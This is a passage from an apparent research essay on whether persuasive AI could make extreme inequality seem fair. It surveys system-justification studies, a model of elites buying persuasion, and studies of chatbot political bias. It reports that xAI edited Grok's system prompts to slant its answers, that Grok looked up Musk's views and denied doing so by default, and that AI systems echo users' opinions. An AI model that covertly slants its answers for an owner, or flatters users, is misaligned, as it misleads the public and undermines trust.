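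Rubin and colleagues have since expanded the list of explanations to eight. For instance, members of a low-status group might take comfort in comparing themselves with an even lower group, or conform to their own group's habit of supporting the system. Having more explanations makes the model harder to refute, because at least one will fit almost any example. Five of the eight apply only where people already see the hierarchy as stable and legitimate, so they may explain why people keep supporting it but are less useful for explaining why they thought it legitimate in the first place.

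### Loyalty to a group and approval of the system

The two theories make different predictions about which disadvantaged people should approve of the system most. In Jost's theory, loyalty to a disadvantaged group competes with the motive to defend the system, so people who care little about their group should approve most. The social identity model usually predicts that people who care a lot about their group will approve most, if they see the hierarchy as stable and legitimate, because in this model approval serves the group.

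Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification*, combined the results of 84 papers covering 395,855 people. For low-status groups as a whole, neither prediction did well. The relationship between identifying with a group and approving of the system was 0.01, on a measure that is almost the same as an ordinary correlation at this size. It was 0.19 for high-status groups. The kind of group made much more difference:

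| What people identify with | Example | All respondents | Low-status groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their nation | Italians | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| A group within society | An ethnic group | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| A group defined by a political struggle | Feminists | −0.31 | −0.34 |

Disadvantaged people who identify strongly with their nation tend to approve of its system, which fits the explanation based on national pride. Jost and his colleagues now say they expect this too, although early versions of their theory did not include it. Both theories also predict that people in a political struggle against the system will approve of it less.

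The theories disagree most about ordinary groups within society, where the relationship for low-status members was close to zero. When Caricati and colleagues divided these groups further, they found small positive relationships of 0.11 where the hierarchy had changed little over time and 0.14 where rank depends on something measurable, such as wealth. They count social class in both categories. This supports the social identity model over Jost's theory, but a relationship of 0.14 accounts for only about 2 percent of the differences between people. The researchers include the model's main developers, and they inferred how stable and legitimate each hierarchy was from the kind of group rather than asking the members.

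None of the studies changed how strongly people identified with a group, so none can show whether identification affects support for the system or the reverse. A person might approve of her country's economy because she is patriotic, or become more patriotic because the economy has treated her well. If patriotism is at least part of the reason people approve, those who lose out to AI may respond very differently depending on whether they think of themselves mainly as citizens of a successful country or as members of a movement of displaced workers.

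### Public deference and private dissent

Everything so far relies on people's answers being sincere. The political scientist James Scott gave reasons to doubt that they are. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he argued that people under someone else's power act respectfully in front of that person and talk differently among themselves. The book opens with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply to a great lord and silently farts. Scott called the respectful performance the public transcript and the private talk the hidden transcript.

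Scott's earlier book *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) is about a Malaysian rice village where he lived in the late 1970s. Combine harvesters had recently taken over much of the work that poor villagers relied on for wages. The poor mostly stayed polite to the richer farmers because they still depended on them for the remaining work and for charity. In private, they called them stingy and accused them of neglecting their obligations. Some pilfered rice, and groups of women tried to organize undeclared boycotts of farmers who hired the machines. A visitor who saw only the politeness could easily have concluded that the poor accepted what had happened to them.

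Scott distinguished two theories of false consciousness. According to the thick theory, the ruling ideology persuades people at the bottom that the values used to justify their position are correct, so they see it as legitimate. According to the thin theory, it persuades them only that their position is natural and inevitable, so they acquiesce out of resignation. Scott thought the thick theory was generally untenable. He found the thin theory more plausible but still wrong, because even people who had never known another social order could imagine their own turned upside down, and many did so in folk tales, carnivals and religious visions.

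He allowed for two exceptions. People may come to believe in their own subordination if many of them can expect to hold power one day, as the young can in a society ruled by elders. They may also do so if the powerful isolate them from one another and watch them closely, so that they have nowhere to develop a hidden transcript. Something a little like this could happen to the claims handler if she worked from home and discussed her pay cut only with a chatbot that her employer monitored.

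If Scott is right, poor respondents may see the interviewer as a representative of the people in charge and give a safe answer. Surveys would then overstate how many people approve, especially among those with the most to fear. Consistent with this, Brandt and colleagues found that the gap between high-status and low-status people was largest in countries with the most civil liberties and too small to detect reliably in those with the fewest. Low-status people in repressive countries could have been hiding their doubts, or propaganda could have persuaded them.

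Fear should also raise average approval in less free countries, but the evidence conflicts. Valdes and colleagues report that Brandt's 2013 study found more approval where civil liberties were weaker, but they found no reliable relationship in their own data.

Scott's objection is weaker for anonymous surveys in democracies. He drew many of his examples from slavery, serfdom and caste, where an honest remark could lead to a beating or worse. A Dutch student who calls society unfair in an online questionnaire risks very little. If deference does distort the results, it most likely hides doubt among the disadvantaged, which would strengthen the view that most of them do not believe in the system.

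### The gap and the level

The status-legitimacy hypothesis is about the gap between high-status and low-status people. It does not say how many people at the bottom endorse the system, which is the level. The two can come apart completely, as in these invented countries:

| Invented case | Richest fifth who call the system fair | Poorest fifth who call it fair | Status-legitimacy hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
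| Country A | 70% | 45% | Fails |
| Country B | 20% | 30% | Holds |
| Country A after approval rises by 12 points in every group | 82% | 57% | Fails by the same margin |

Nearly half of the poorest people in Country A endorse the system, even though the hypothesis clearly fails there. The hypothesis holds in Country B, where fewer than a third of the poorest people do. Suppose persuasive AI raised approval in Country A by 12 points at every income level. Most of the poorest people there would then call the system fair, but the gap between rich and poor would still be 25 points, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would see no change.

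In surveys, the average person doubts the system slightly more than they approve of it. People in the 30-country study averaged −0.64 for general approval of the system, on a scale from −3 to +3. If their scores follow a bell curve, about 29 percent of them approved more than they disapproved. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 100, the 15-point gap puts someone on the bottom rung of the ladder at roughly 31 and someone on the top rung at 46. Both scores are below the midpoint of 50, so even people at the top doubted the system more than they approved of it, on average. In the 42-country survey, the average was about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Income made little difference there, so the poor were probably not far below that average.

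These figures suggest that most disadvantaged people do doubt the system, but a substantial minority endorse it. The estimates are rough, and the questions were about society in general, not extreme wealth. Brandt and colleagues did not formally test whether their questions measure the same thing in every country, so it is harder to compare levels of endorsement between countries than to compare rich and poor people within one country.

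The surveys contain only indirect evidence about how easily endorsement can change. People's approval depends partly on whether their side is in government, which can change overnight. Approval is also higher among people who believe that people can get ahead, a belief a chatbot could encourage or undermine. Buchel and colleagues found that people's ideas of fair pay closely followed their beliefs about actual pay. People whose estimate of the gap between top and bottom earners was twice as large typically accepted a gap almost 40 percent larger. These are all correlations, so they do not prove that changing one belief would change the other.

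Persuasive AI could therefore make extreme inequality feel legitimate to many of those who lose by it, even if the poor always approve less than the rich. Whether it does depends on how many of the disadvantaged already endorse the system and how easily conversations with AI can change their minds, in either direction. We can infer little about either from the gap in approval between rich and poor.

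## The case that AI makes acceptance of inequality cheap to produce

People who gain from inequality have always had a reason to persuade everyone else that it is fair. In the past they did so by paying for newspapers, broadcasters, election campaigns or influence over schools. These methods worked slowly and gave millions of people the same message. An LLM can cheaply write a different argument for each person and answer their objections. If persuasion becomes this cheap, those who gain from inequality may buy much more of it, and the minority of disadvantaged people who endorse the system could grow.

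### A model of elites that pay for public support

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, works out what elites would do as persuasion gets cheaper. In this mathematical model, an elite needs majority support to choose between two policies, such as taxing AI profits or leaving them alone. Each period goes as follows:

1. The elite learns which policy currently suits it. This can change from one period to the next.
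2. It sees how many people support each policy and decides how many minds to change. Persuading a few people is cheap, but the cost rises faster and faster as the number grows.
3. The policy with majority support takes effect. If the public is split exactly in half, the elite chooses.
4. Opinion stays where the elite left it until the next period.

Suppose blocking a tax on AI profits is worth 1 to the elite, and changing the minds of a share x of the public costs k × x², where k is the price of persuasion. If 65 percent of people want the tax, the elite has to win over 15 percent of the public to block it. When k is 100, that costs 100 × 0.15², or 2.25, which is more than the 1 the elite would gain, so it gives up. When k falls to 25, the cost is only 0.56, so the elite pays it.

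With a single elite, the model predicts that the public ends up divided rather than contented. The elite never pays to push support for its policy past 50 percent, because a larger majority costs more and brings no extra benefit. It also has a reason to keep people divided, because it may later want a different policy. For example, owners of AI companies might oppose a safety law this year but want it in five years, when it would keep out new competitors. Shifting the majority would then cost them little if the public were evenly split, but a lot if it were united behind their old position. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". The cheaper persuasion is, the faster the elite moves opinion toward an even split.

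An elite that always wanted low taxes would not need this flexibility, but it would still stop once half the public agreed. A real campaign would want a margin for error, which the model leaves out. Even with that margin, it could win by persuading the people who were easiest to convince, and many of the poorest might not be among them.

Kunievsky then adds a second elite with opposite aims, and the two take turns in power. An evenly divided public is now a risk to whichever elite is in power, because its rival can tip opinion back just as cheaply. The elite may therefore pay for a majority so large that the rival would not find it worth overturning, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". With the same invented numbers, and a rival who has the last move, the results are:

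| Price of persuasion (k) | Largest shift worth paying for | Majority the rival would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percentage points | 60% |
| 25 | 20 percentage points | 70% |
| 2 | Any shift needed to reach half | None |

Cheaper persuasion can therefore produce broader agreement, but once it is very cheap, any majority can be overturned, and opinion in Kunievsky's simulations moves back toward an even split. Building a large majority is worthwhile only if opinion is already partway there. The agreement need not favour the rich, since an elite that wanted high taxes could lock in support for them instead.

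The model assumes that persuasion works, and it does not include inequality. It is also about support for policies, and that support can change even if perceived legitimacy does not.

### Commissioned campaigns

Wealthy people already pay for campaigns, which are the most obvious way to buy consent. In November 2026, Tait reported in Fortune that billionaires had spent nearly $400 million to defeat a wealth tax in California. Supporters of taxing the rich won all three income tax measures on the same ballot, so the spending did not turn voters against such taxes in general.

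With AI, that money could persuade more people. At $100 per persuaded voter, the estimate for traditional campaigning given earlier, $400 million would persuade 4 million people. At the estimated $48 to $74 for LLMs, it would persuade between 5.4 and 8.3 million, if a campaign could get that many people to talk to a chatbot. This saving is useful but limited. In the invented example above, halving the price from 100 to 50 would raise the largest shift worth paying for from 10 points to only about 14.

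Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaign strategists using AI to simulate how voters will react to events and to scan social media for changes in opinion. One operative expected AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that researchers and AI companies also expect campaigns to build their own chatbots to answer voters' questions.

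A campaign can also influence the chatbots people already use. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on how chatbots presented the candidates in Georgia's Senate race. The chatbots repeatedly drew on Democrat Jon Ossoff's web pages because those pages were detailed and clearly labelled. On the economy, however, the researchers found that Republicans had the advantage in getting their story across. A group that wanted chatbots to defend large fortunes could publish clear, well-sourced pages for them to find, and its opponents could do the same without a billionaire's budget.

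### An owner's control of default answers

The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience. Within hours, the owner can change the answers all users receive by editing the system prompt.

The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, the New York Times tested it with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters recreated older versions of Grok by giving the model the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. FlowingData (2025) quotes the main result, which is that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about the government or the economy. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination,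 had moved to the left.

The system prompts seem to have caused much of the slant. They included instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and not to trust mainstream media blindly. xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and The Decoder reports that this version answered the same questions much more neutrally.

Some commentators took Grok's leftward shift on social issues as a sign that Musk had limited control. That shift may matter less for inequality, since a chatbot can defend both abortion rights and billionaires. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* gives better evidence of poor control. In early July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's next update moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and the company reversed the change within days.

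Grok's answers sometimes followed Musk's own opinions closely. When a user asked about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation." Musk promised to "fix that by morning," and the answer became "low fertility rates," one of his frequent concerns (WUSF, 2025). AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that the next version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's posts before answering some questions. Asked about New York's mayoral election, it warned that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision." The chatbot of the world's richest man thus assessed a pay rise for poor workers partly by its fit with its owner's views. But AFP found that most of Grok's answers did not mention Musk, and Futurism's *Wake Up Sheeple* reports that Grok told one user the American economy had done better under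 Democrats.

Researchers have since found political slant in other answers and articles from xAI's models. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) summarises a study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, which asked chatbots to choose between candidates in nearly 500 elections. Grok recommended the Republican in 92 percent of them, while OpenAI's GPT leaned towards Democrats. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so much of its slant seems to have come from the sources it found online, many of which were conservative.

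xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that competes with Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a program that estimates whether the author of a text supports conservatives or liberals to compare biographies of American politicians in the two encyclopedias. In February 2026, 89 percent of the Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia, against 53 percent of the Democratic ones. The difference depended on the politicians' own ideology. Grokipedia's articles on strong conservatives read as further right than Wikipedia's, and its articles on strong liberals as further left. The program cannot fully separate an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's positions at greater length.

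Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four LLMs judge the neutrality of articles on members of government. They found that Grokipedia was biased in favour of most politicians, especially those on the economic right. Grokipedia can also influence people who never visit it, because AI systems cite it. Koch and Posztos quote a count of about 356,000 such citations by March 2026.

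This research shows that a chatbot's owner can change its default answers on economic questions quickly and cheaply, if rather clumsily. None of it measured what chatbots told users about extreme wealth, or whether users changed their minds.

### The appearance of neutrality

People may also accept an outcome more readily when it seems to come from a machine with nothing to gain. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this idea in eight studies. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some learned that a human recruiter had rated women lower, and others that an algorithm had. The table gives the average answers from the seven studies that compared the two.

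| What participants rated | Participants | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| How prejudiced the recruiter or algorithm was (0–100) | 230 | 54 | 72 |
| Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 770 | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company that discriminated (0–100) | 458 | 65 | 60 |
| Blame, punishment and anger toward the company (0–100) | 211 | 54 | 60 |
| Outrage, among Norwegian technology workers (1–7) | 155 | 6.16 | 6.60 |
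| Outrage at similar discrimination at Amazon (1–7) | 783, in four groups | 5.52 | 5.85 |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination (0–100) | 225, all men | 49 | 67 |

Participants were usually less outraged by the algorithm, apparently because they thought it less likely to dislike women. Among the Norwegian workers, the difference in outrage was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

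The exception is outrage at the company. Participants disliked the use of an algorithm to screen applicants even before they learned of any discrimination. Learning of it raised their outrage by 41 points, compared with 49 points when the recruiter was human, and the two groups ended up about equally angry. The small difference in the table could easily be due to chance. In the eighth study, participants thought the same algorithm more prejudiced when its description made it sound human, but they were no more outraged.

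The effect on outrage is modest. Two of the studies did not reliably detect it at first, and the researchers then recruited more participants, which makes a false positive somewhat more likely. But they also found the effect in five other experiments, with sizes from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. In that sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women, but the difference among women was borderline. People who lose out may therefore be harder to pacify than onlookers.

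Later research mostly supports the finding but adds complications. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) also concludes that people may underreact when algorithms discriminate, and warns that this could make harmful stereotypes seem normal. *For Me or Against Me?* is more relevant to the disadvantaged because its participants faced unfavourable decisions themselves. They thought these decisions were fairer, and reacted less negatively, when AI made them instead of a person.

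In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 76 of the 130 people who worked with a biased hiring algorithm did not notice the bias. On average, though, those given the biased algorithm rated it less fair than others rated an unbiased one. Trust in machines may also be fragile. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that one AI's immoral act damages people's moral view of AIs in general more than one person's immoral act damages their view of people in general.

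### Whether less outrage means more legitimacy

Someone can be less angry about an outcome and still think it is wrong. People get less angry at a flood than at an arsonist, but they do not think flood victims deserved to lose their homes. In the study of outrage at the company, participants also rated how fair its hiring was. On average, they found it very unfair whether an algorithm or a person had discriminated, with ratings of 18 and 20 out of 100 respectively.

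Suppose the claims handler learns that an AI system, not her manager, set her 20% pay cut. She might stop blaming her manager and see no point in complaining, yet believe the company owes her the money. Her acquiescence could still help the owners, since Bigman and colleagues suggest that lower outrage may weaken collective action against discrimination.

*For Me or Against Me?* goes further, because its participants did think the AI's decisions were fairer. But a person can think a decision about her was fair without thinking the whole distribution of wealth is fair. These experiments also tested only AI that makes decisions, so they don't show whether a chatbot that argues for the owners would benefit from the same appearance of neutrality, though it might.

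### Whether owners would want to do this

Musk has complained that Grok is too "woke" and repeats what established media say, which is different from wanting poor people to accept inequality. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, considered it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes to Grok. Employees can also interfere, as one did in May 2025 by adding a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt without authorisation.

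Koch and Posztos looked for signs that Grokipedia served Musk's political goals. Musk's campaign group, America PAC, reported spending more than $270 million on the 2024 and 2026 elections. Grokipedia's biographies of 27 Republicans in races where the group spent heavily were not reliably more slanted than those of 31 Republicans in similar races where it spent nothing. This makes crude favouritism toward Musk's candidates less likely, but an owner could promote an economic outlook without favouring particular candidates.

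An owner might also shift a chatbot's answers about inequality without meaning to. For example, an instruction to distrust mainstream media, written because of an unrelated dispute, could change what the chatbot tells people about taxes and wages.

The wealthy may also come to need consent less. In Kunievsky's model, elites pay for persuasion only because they need a majority. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that as AI replaces human work and participation, citizens lose the leverage that has made those in power answer to them. An owner who no longer depends on workers or voters could settle for people putting up with inequality without believing it is fair. If so, the wealthy would have the most reason to pay for persuasion while AI was making them richer but voters could still tax them.

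### Whether rivals and leaks would expose it

Outsiders noticed the changes to Grok quickly. xAI changed the system prompt on a Monday in July 2025, and by Tuesday Quiroz-Gutierrez had reported users' complaints about it. Grok 4 came out that Wednesday, and a day later the researcher Jeremy Howard published evidence that it was consulting Musk's posts. AFP received a reply from Grok denying that it did this by default.

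These cases were unusually easy to spot because xAI had made Grok's instructions public, as Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Quieter methods, such as changing the grading rules in training, leave no prompt to read, so outsiders would have to find the slant by auditing the answers. Even published instructions may be incomplete. The researchers in Begeek's article found that some of Grok's queries contained extra instructions that users could not see. Publicity also did not keep the "politically incorrect" instruction out for long. xAI withdrew it after the Hitler scandal but restored a prompt containing it on 15 July.

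Rival companies have a commercial reason to expose one another, and people who distrust one chatbot can use another. This competition protects users best when the owners disagree. The rivals Kunievsky describes want opposite policies, but the owners of competing AI companies may all want low taxes on AI profits. On that question they could act more like a single elite, even without coordinating. However, most chatbots' default answers currently lean left, which suggests that their owners have not yet done much to promote this shared interest through them.

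Exposure could also destroy the appearance of neutrality. In the study set at Amazon, Bigman and colleagues told one group that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly. Outrage in that group averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human recruiter. It averaged 4.96 among participants told that the company was run by women and treated them well. If people judge chatbots the same way, an owner as famous as Musk would struggle to pass off a defence of billionaires as impartial. A company with little-known owners or a reputation for fairness might find it much easier.

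## The case that AI would make inequality harder to justify

Most chatbots currently lean somewhat to the left on political questions, and at least one has argued for higher taxes on the wealthy. If that continues, they may be more likely to tell the claims handler that the owners should share their gains than that they deserve to keep them. She can also ask a chatbot what her employer owes her. And she may doubt that anyone earned a fortune that machines produced. AI could therefore leave the people who lose out less convinced that inequality is fair.

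### What chatbots say about the rich and the poor

In June 2026, the Washington Post published a test of six AI models on 30 political questions each. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and endorsed raising taxes on the wealthy. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the share was 70 percent for DeepSeek, 43 percent for Claude, 40 percent for Grok and 7 percent for Google's Gemini, which nearly always presented both sides.

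The Post limited each answer to 30 words, which left little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes a rerun of the test without the Post's instructions on length and style, in which the share of one-sided left-leaning answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell to 34 percent. It fell to about 16 percent when the rerun also left out fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. AI judges still placed about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's remaining answers at least slightly left of centre, but only about a tenth clearly on the left. They rated 81 percent of Claude's answers as even-handed.

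Supporting a tax is different from considering inequality illegitimate, so these tests do not show whether chatbots consider it legitimate. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) come closer in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a 42-question survey of beliefs about the world, ten times each. All eight described the sociopolitical order as unjust, but that answer could be based on dictatorship or racism rather than the distribution of wealth.

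Becchetti and Solferino (2025), in *Unveiling Biases in AI*, asked ChatGPT questions from the European Social Survey. ChatGPT mostly disagreed that people get what they deserve. They also asked it to place itself on an 11-point scale from left to right. Europeans who gave the same answers as ChatGPT on inequality placed themselves about 3 points further left than it did. Those who gave the same answers on the size of government placed themselves at nearly the same point as ChatGPT.

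All this might be a sign of impartiality, though defenders of inequality can dismiss it as bias. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that a model has no inherited wealth and loses nothing when taxes rise. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice as if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor. People cannot really forget their own position, but a model has none to forget. Neuman warns that a model may still reflect the interests of the institutions that built it, or just repeat the moderate language that its trainers rewarded. Even so, a chatbot's apparent neutrality could make its criticism of the owners persuasive, as well as its defence of them.

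### Economic cause and effect

People often defend inequality by its consequences, for example by arguing that a higher minimum wage would destroy jobs. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models judge such consequences accurately. They identified 1,056 findings from leading economics and finance journals on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. In 878 cases, the published result matched one side's expectation. They then asked 20 models to predict the results.

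On average, the models were right 70 percent of the time when the evidence favoured intervention and 60 percent when it favoured the market. Seventeen of the 20 did better on the intervention side, though the size of the gap varied widely:

| Model | Correct when evidence favours intervention | Correct when evidence favours the market |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 72.2% | 57.1% |
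| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |

The average gap was almost 15 points on welfare and redistribution, but only 1 point on trade. A chatbot with this tendency would sometimes tell the claims handler that a policy to help people like her works, despite evidence that it doesn't. That would weaken the argument that prosperity requires inequality.

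Part of the gap may come from sensible guessing. The evidence favoured intervention in 58 percent of the cases, and when the models picked a side, they chose intervention about 60 percent of the time. A model that guesses the more common result when unsure will do better on the cases where that result is correct. Lee and colleagues found that the gap remained when they compared equally difficult questions, but they acknowledge that the published research may itself be skewed.

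### Answers that do not fit a left-right scale

A chatbot whose questionnaire answers lean left can still give voting advice that helps the right. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), popular models' answers placed them at or to the left of the centre of Danish politics. But when the researchers asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters, they recommended three disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the centrist Moderates, and Liberal Alliance, which favours free markets.

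Social budgets also produce a mixed pattern. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average, the models gave pensions about 15 percent, whereas European countries typically spend 40 to 45 percent. The models gave housing almost 9 percent, against a typical 2 percent, and employment about 11 percent, against 5 or 6. A simple left-wing lean would not explain such low spending on pensions. The researchers suggest that the models' allocations follow what people argue about most in public.

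The experiment probably exaggerates these differences. The twelve areas included education and the environment, which are not in the list of typical spending shares, so any money for them had to come out of the other areas' shares. The instructions also mentioned housing problems in both countries. And the models disagreed, with Claude giving Spanish pensions 26 percent and GPT-4o giving them 8.

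Models' explanations of success and failure are even harder to classify politically. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that models tend to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to circumstances. If a chatbot did this with the claims handler, it would tell her that the pay cut was not her fault and that the owners had earned their gains. That might comfort her, and it would support the owners' claim to their money.

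*Fair Like Us?* (2026) offers better support for the view that chatbots will apply strict standards of fairness. It compared how models and people judge ways of dividing a set of items. Most models were more likely than people to call a division fair if nobody preferred someone else's share, and less likely to call any other division fair. Extreme inequality fails that standard, since almost anyone at the bottom would prefer the owners' share. But judging how a set of items is divided is much simpler than judging wealth that people say they have earned.

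### Pressure to change the defaults

Governments and owners can push for different answers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the US government not to use "woke" AI. That October, OpenAI said GPT-5 showed 30 percent less political bias than its earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). The pressure seems to have had limited effect so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much in response to politics in Washington. But the newest models have moved toward the market side on the economic questions that Lee and colleagues used, and their results do not show why.

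Companies also have a commercial reason to remove the lean from their chatbots. The researchers who designed the Post's questions had earlier asked 10,000 Americans to rate chatbots' answers. People preferred neutral answers even to answers that agreed with their own party. A neutral chatbot would no longer criticise the owners by default, though it would not defend them either. Schaul notes an argument that middle-ground positions tend to benefit the stronger side. If a chatbot gave the claims handler equally good cases for and against her pay cut, she might conclude that the cut's fairness was a matter of opinion and not worth fighting over.

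A chatbot's lean may also matter less in ordinary use, because few people ask it whether society is just. The claims handler is more likely to ask how to live on less money. The lean does appear outside questionnaires. In the longer role-plays of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left and Grok leaned right. But a few words of instruction can change the views a model expresses. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told models only "You are a tax accountant," their answers shifted toward a more hierarchical view of authority. An employer's instructions to a help-desk chatbot could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

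An AI's answers also depend on the views users express. In a conversation from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a user argued that a contest winner deserved the prize money, and the AI called this "a clear and internally consistent stance". *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) raises the possibility that tests of political slant partly measure this kind of agreement. People who already think inequality is fair may therefore hear little criticism of it, whatever views the AI expresses by default.

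### Whether fortunes made with AI seem deserved

Many people think the rich deserve their money because they worked for it, which is harder to argue when AI did much of the work. In *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution* (Vesely and Amaris, 2025), 750 participants chose the income distributions they preferred in hypothetical scenarios. They chose somewhat more equal distributions when AI could explain the initial differences in income. The researchers caution that the shift was "not dramatic" and does not by itself call for a fundamental change in redistributive policy. It is also unclear how much of the shift was about fairness, since people might want more equality because they think AI's gains are undeserved or because they feel sorry for anyone it replaces.

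How people judge earnings from AI-assisted work may depend on the kind of work. In *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work*, Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which pairs of people either count zeros in a grid of numbers or write a children's story, some of them with a chatbot's help. The better performer gets €6 and the other gets nothing, and a third person can then redistribute the money. The researchers predict that using AI will look like skill in the counting task and like cheating in the story task, so people will redistribute more when AI helped with the stories. Their presentation contains no results yet. The owners of an AI company differ from both kinds of worker because they profit when other people use the tool, and some of them can also say that they built it.

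People who think AI's gains should be shared may still do little about it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, and others read none. All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, but the optimistic and balanced ones also reduced the share of people willing to sign a petition on AI policy by about 3 percentage points.

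Other research gives conflicting results on whether AI increases support for redistribution:

- Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had British adults try generative AI, in an experiment with 1,041 participants. Those who tried it became more supportive of progressive social policy, although they did not feel that their own jobs were at greater risk.
- Anelli and colleagues, whose 2025 experiment Battiston and colleagues describe, showed workers videos of an LLM doing the main task of their job. This affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.
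- *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found that Western Europeans in jobs more exposed to AI support redistribution less. These jobs may simply be better paid, or the people in them may expect to gain from AI.

There is also evidence that AI can make people more willing to accept a bad deal. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), people worked for about 40 minutes in the video game Minecraft, some under a human manager and some under an AI. Those with AI managers accepted lower pay without protest or loss of motivation. With one of the AI managers, workers' sense of fairness also depended much less on whether its ratings matched how skilled they thought they were.

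Two trials registered in 2026 could help settle how beliefs about AI affect people's views on redistribution, but the trial registry shows no results from either. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to survey 1,500 people in June. They would tell half of them that AI may raise the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, and that wealthier households own most such assets. Everyone would then answer questions about wealth inequality and taxes on capital. In *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, Okubo and Wagner (2026) are running a trial with about 9,000 people in Japan. Half see an estimate of how many Japanese workers have jobs highly exposed to AI. The researchers plan to repeat their questions about four months later, in early 2027, to see whether any change lasts.

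### Chatbots as a tool for people at the bottom

A company can pay lawyers and consultants to justify a pay cut, but a single employee usually can't afford to hire her own to check the justification. With a chatbot, the claims handler could find out whether the cut breached her contract and what competitors pay for the same job. She could also draft a letter for her colleagues to sign. If the chatbot helped her discover that the company's explanation was false, she would have a reason to stop believing the cut was fair, even if the chatbot never criticised inequality.

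Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* lists experiments in which AI helped less skilled or less experienced customer-support agents, professional writers and management consultants the most. But Lichtinger doubts that this means less inequality. For example, if AI lets a beginner do an expert's job, an employer might pay the expert less. The experiments also measured how well people did their jobs, not how well they could challenge an employer that has AI of its own.

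A chatbot could also turn a shared grievance into a private problem. Suppose it helps the claims handler make a budget, calms her down and improves her CV. She may be better off, but she has less reason to talk to her colleagues and find out that they are angry too. This is conjecture. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes someone who relies on AI even "to cope with an abusive situation," and *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) raises concerns about users isolated by stigma or precarious work schedules, but neither tests whether people who confide in a chatbot become less likely to act together. The Minecraft experiment can't test this either, because its workers couldn't talk to one another. A chatbot could equally suggest that she speak to her colleagues and help her work out what to say.

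## Whether information changes what people accept as fair

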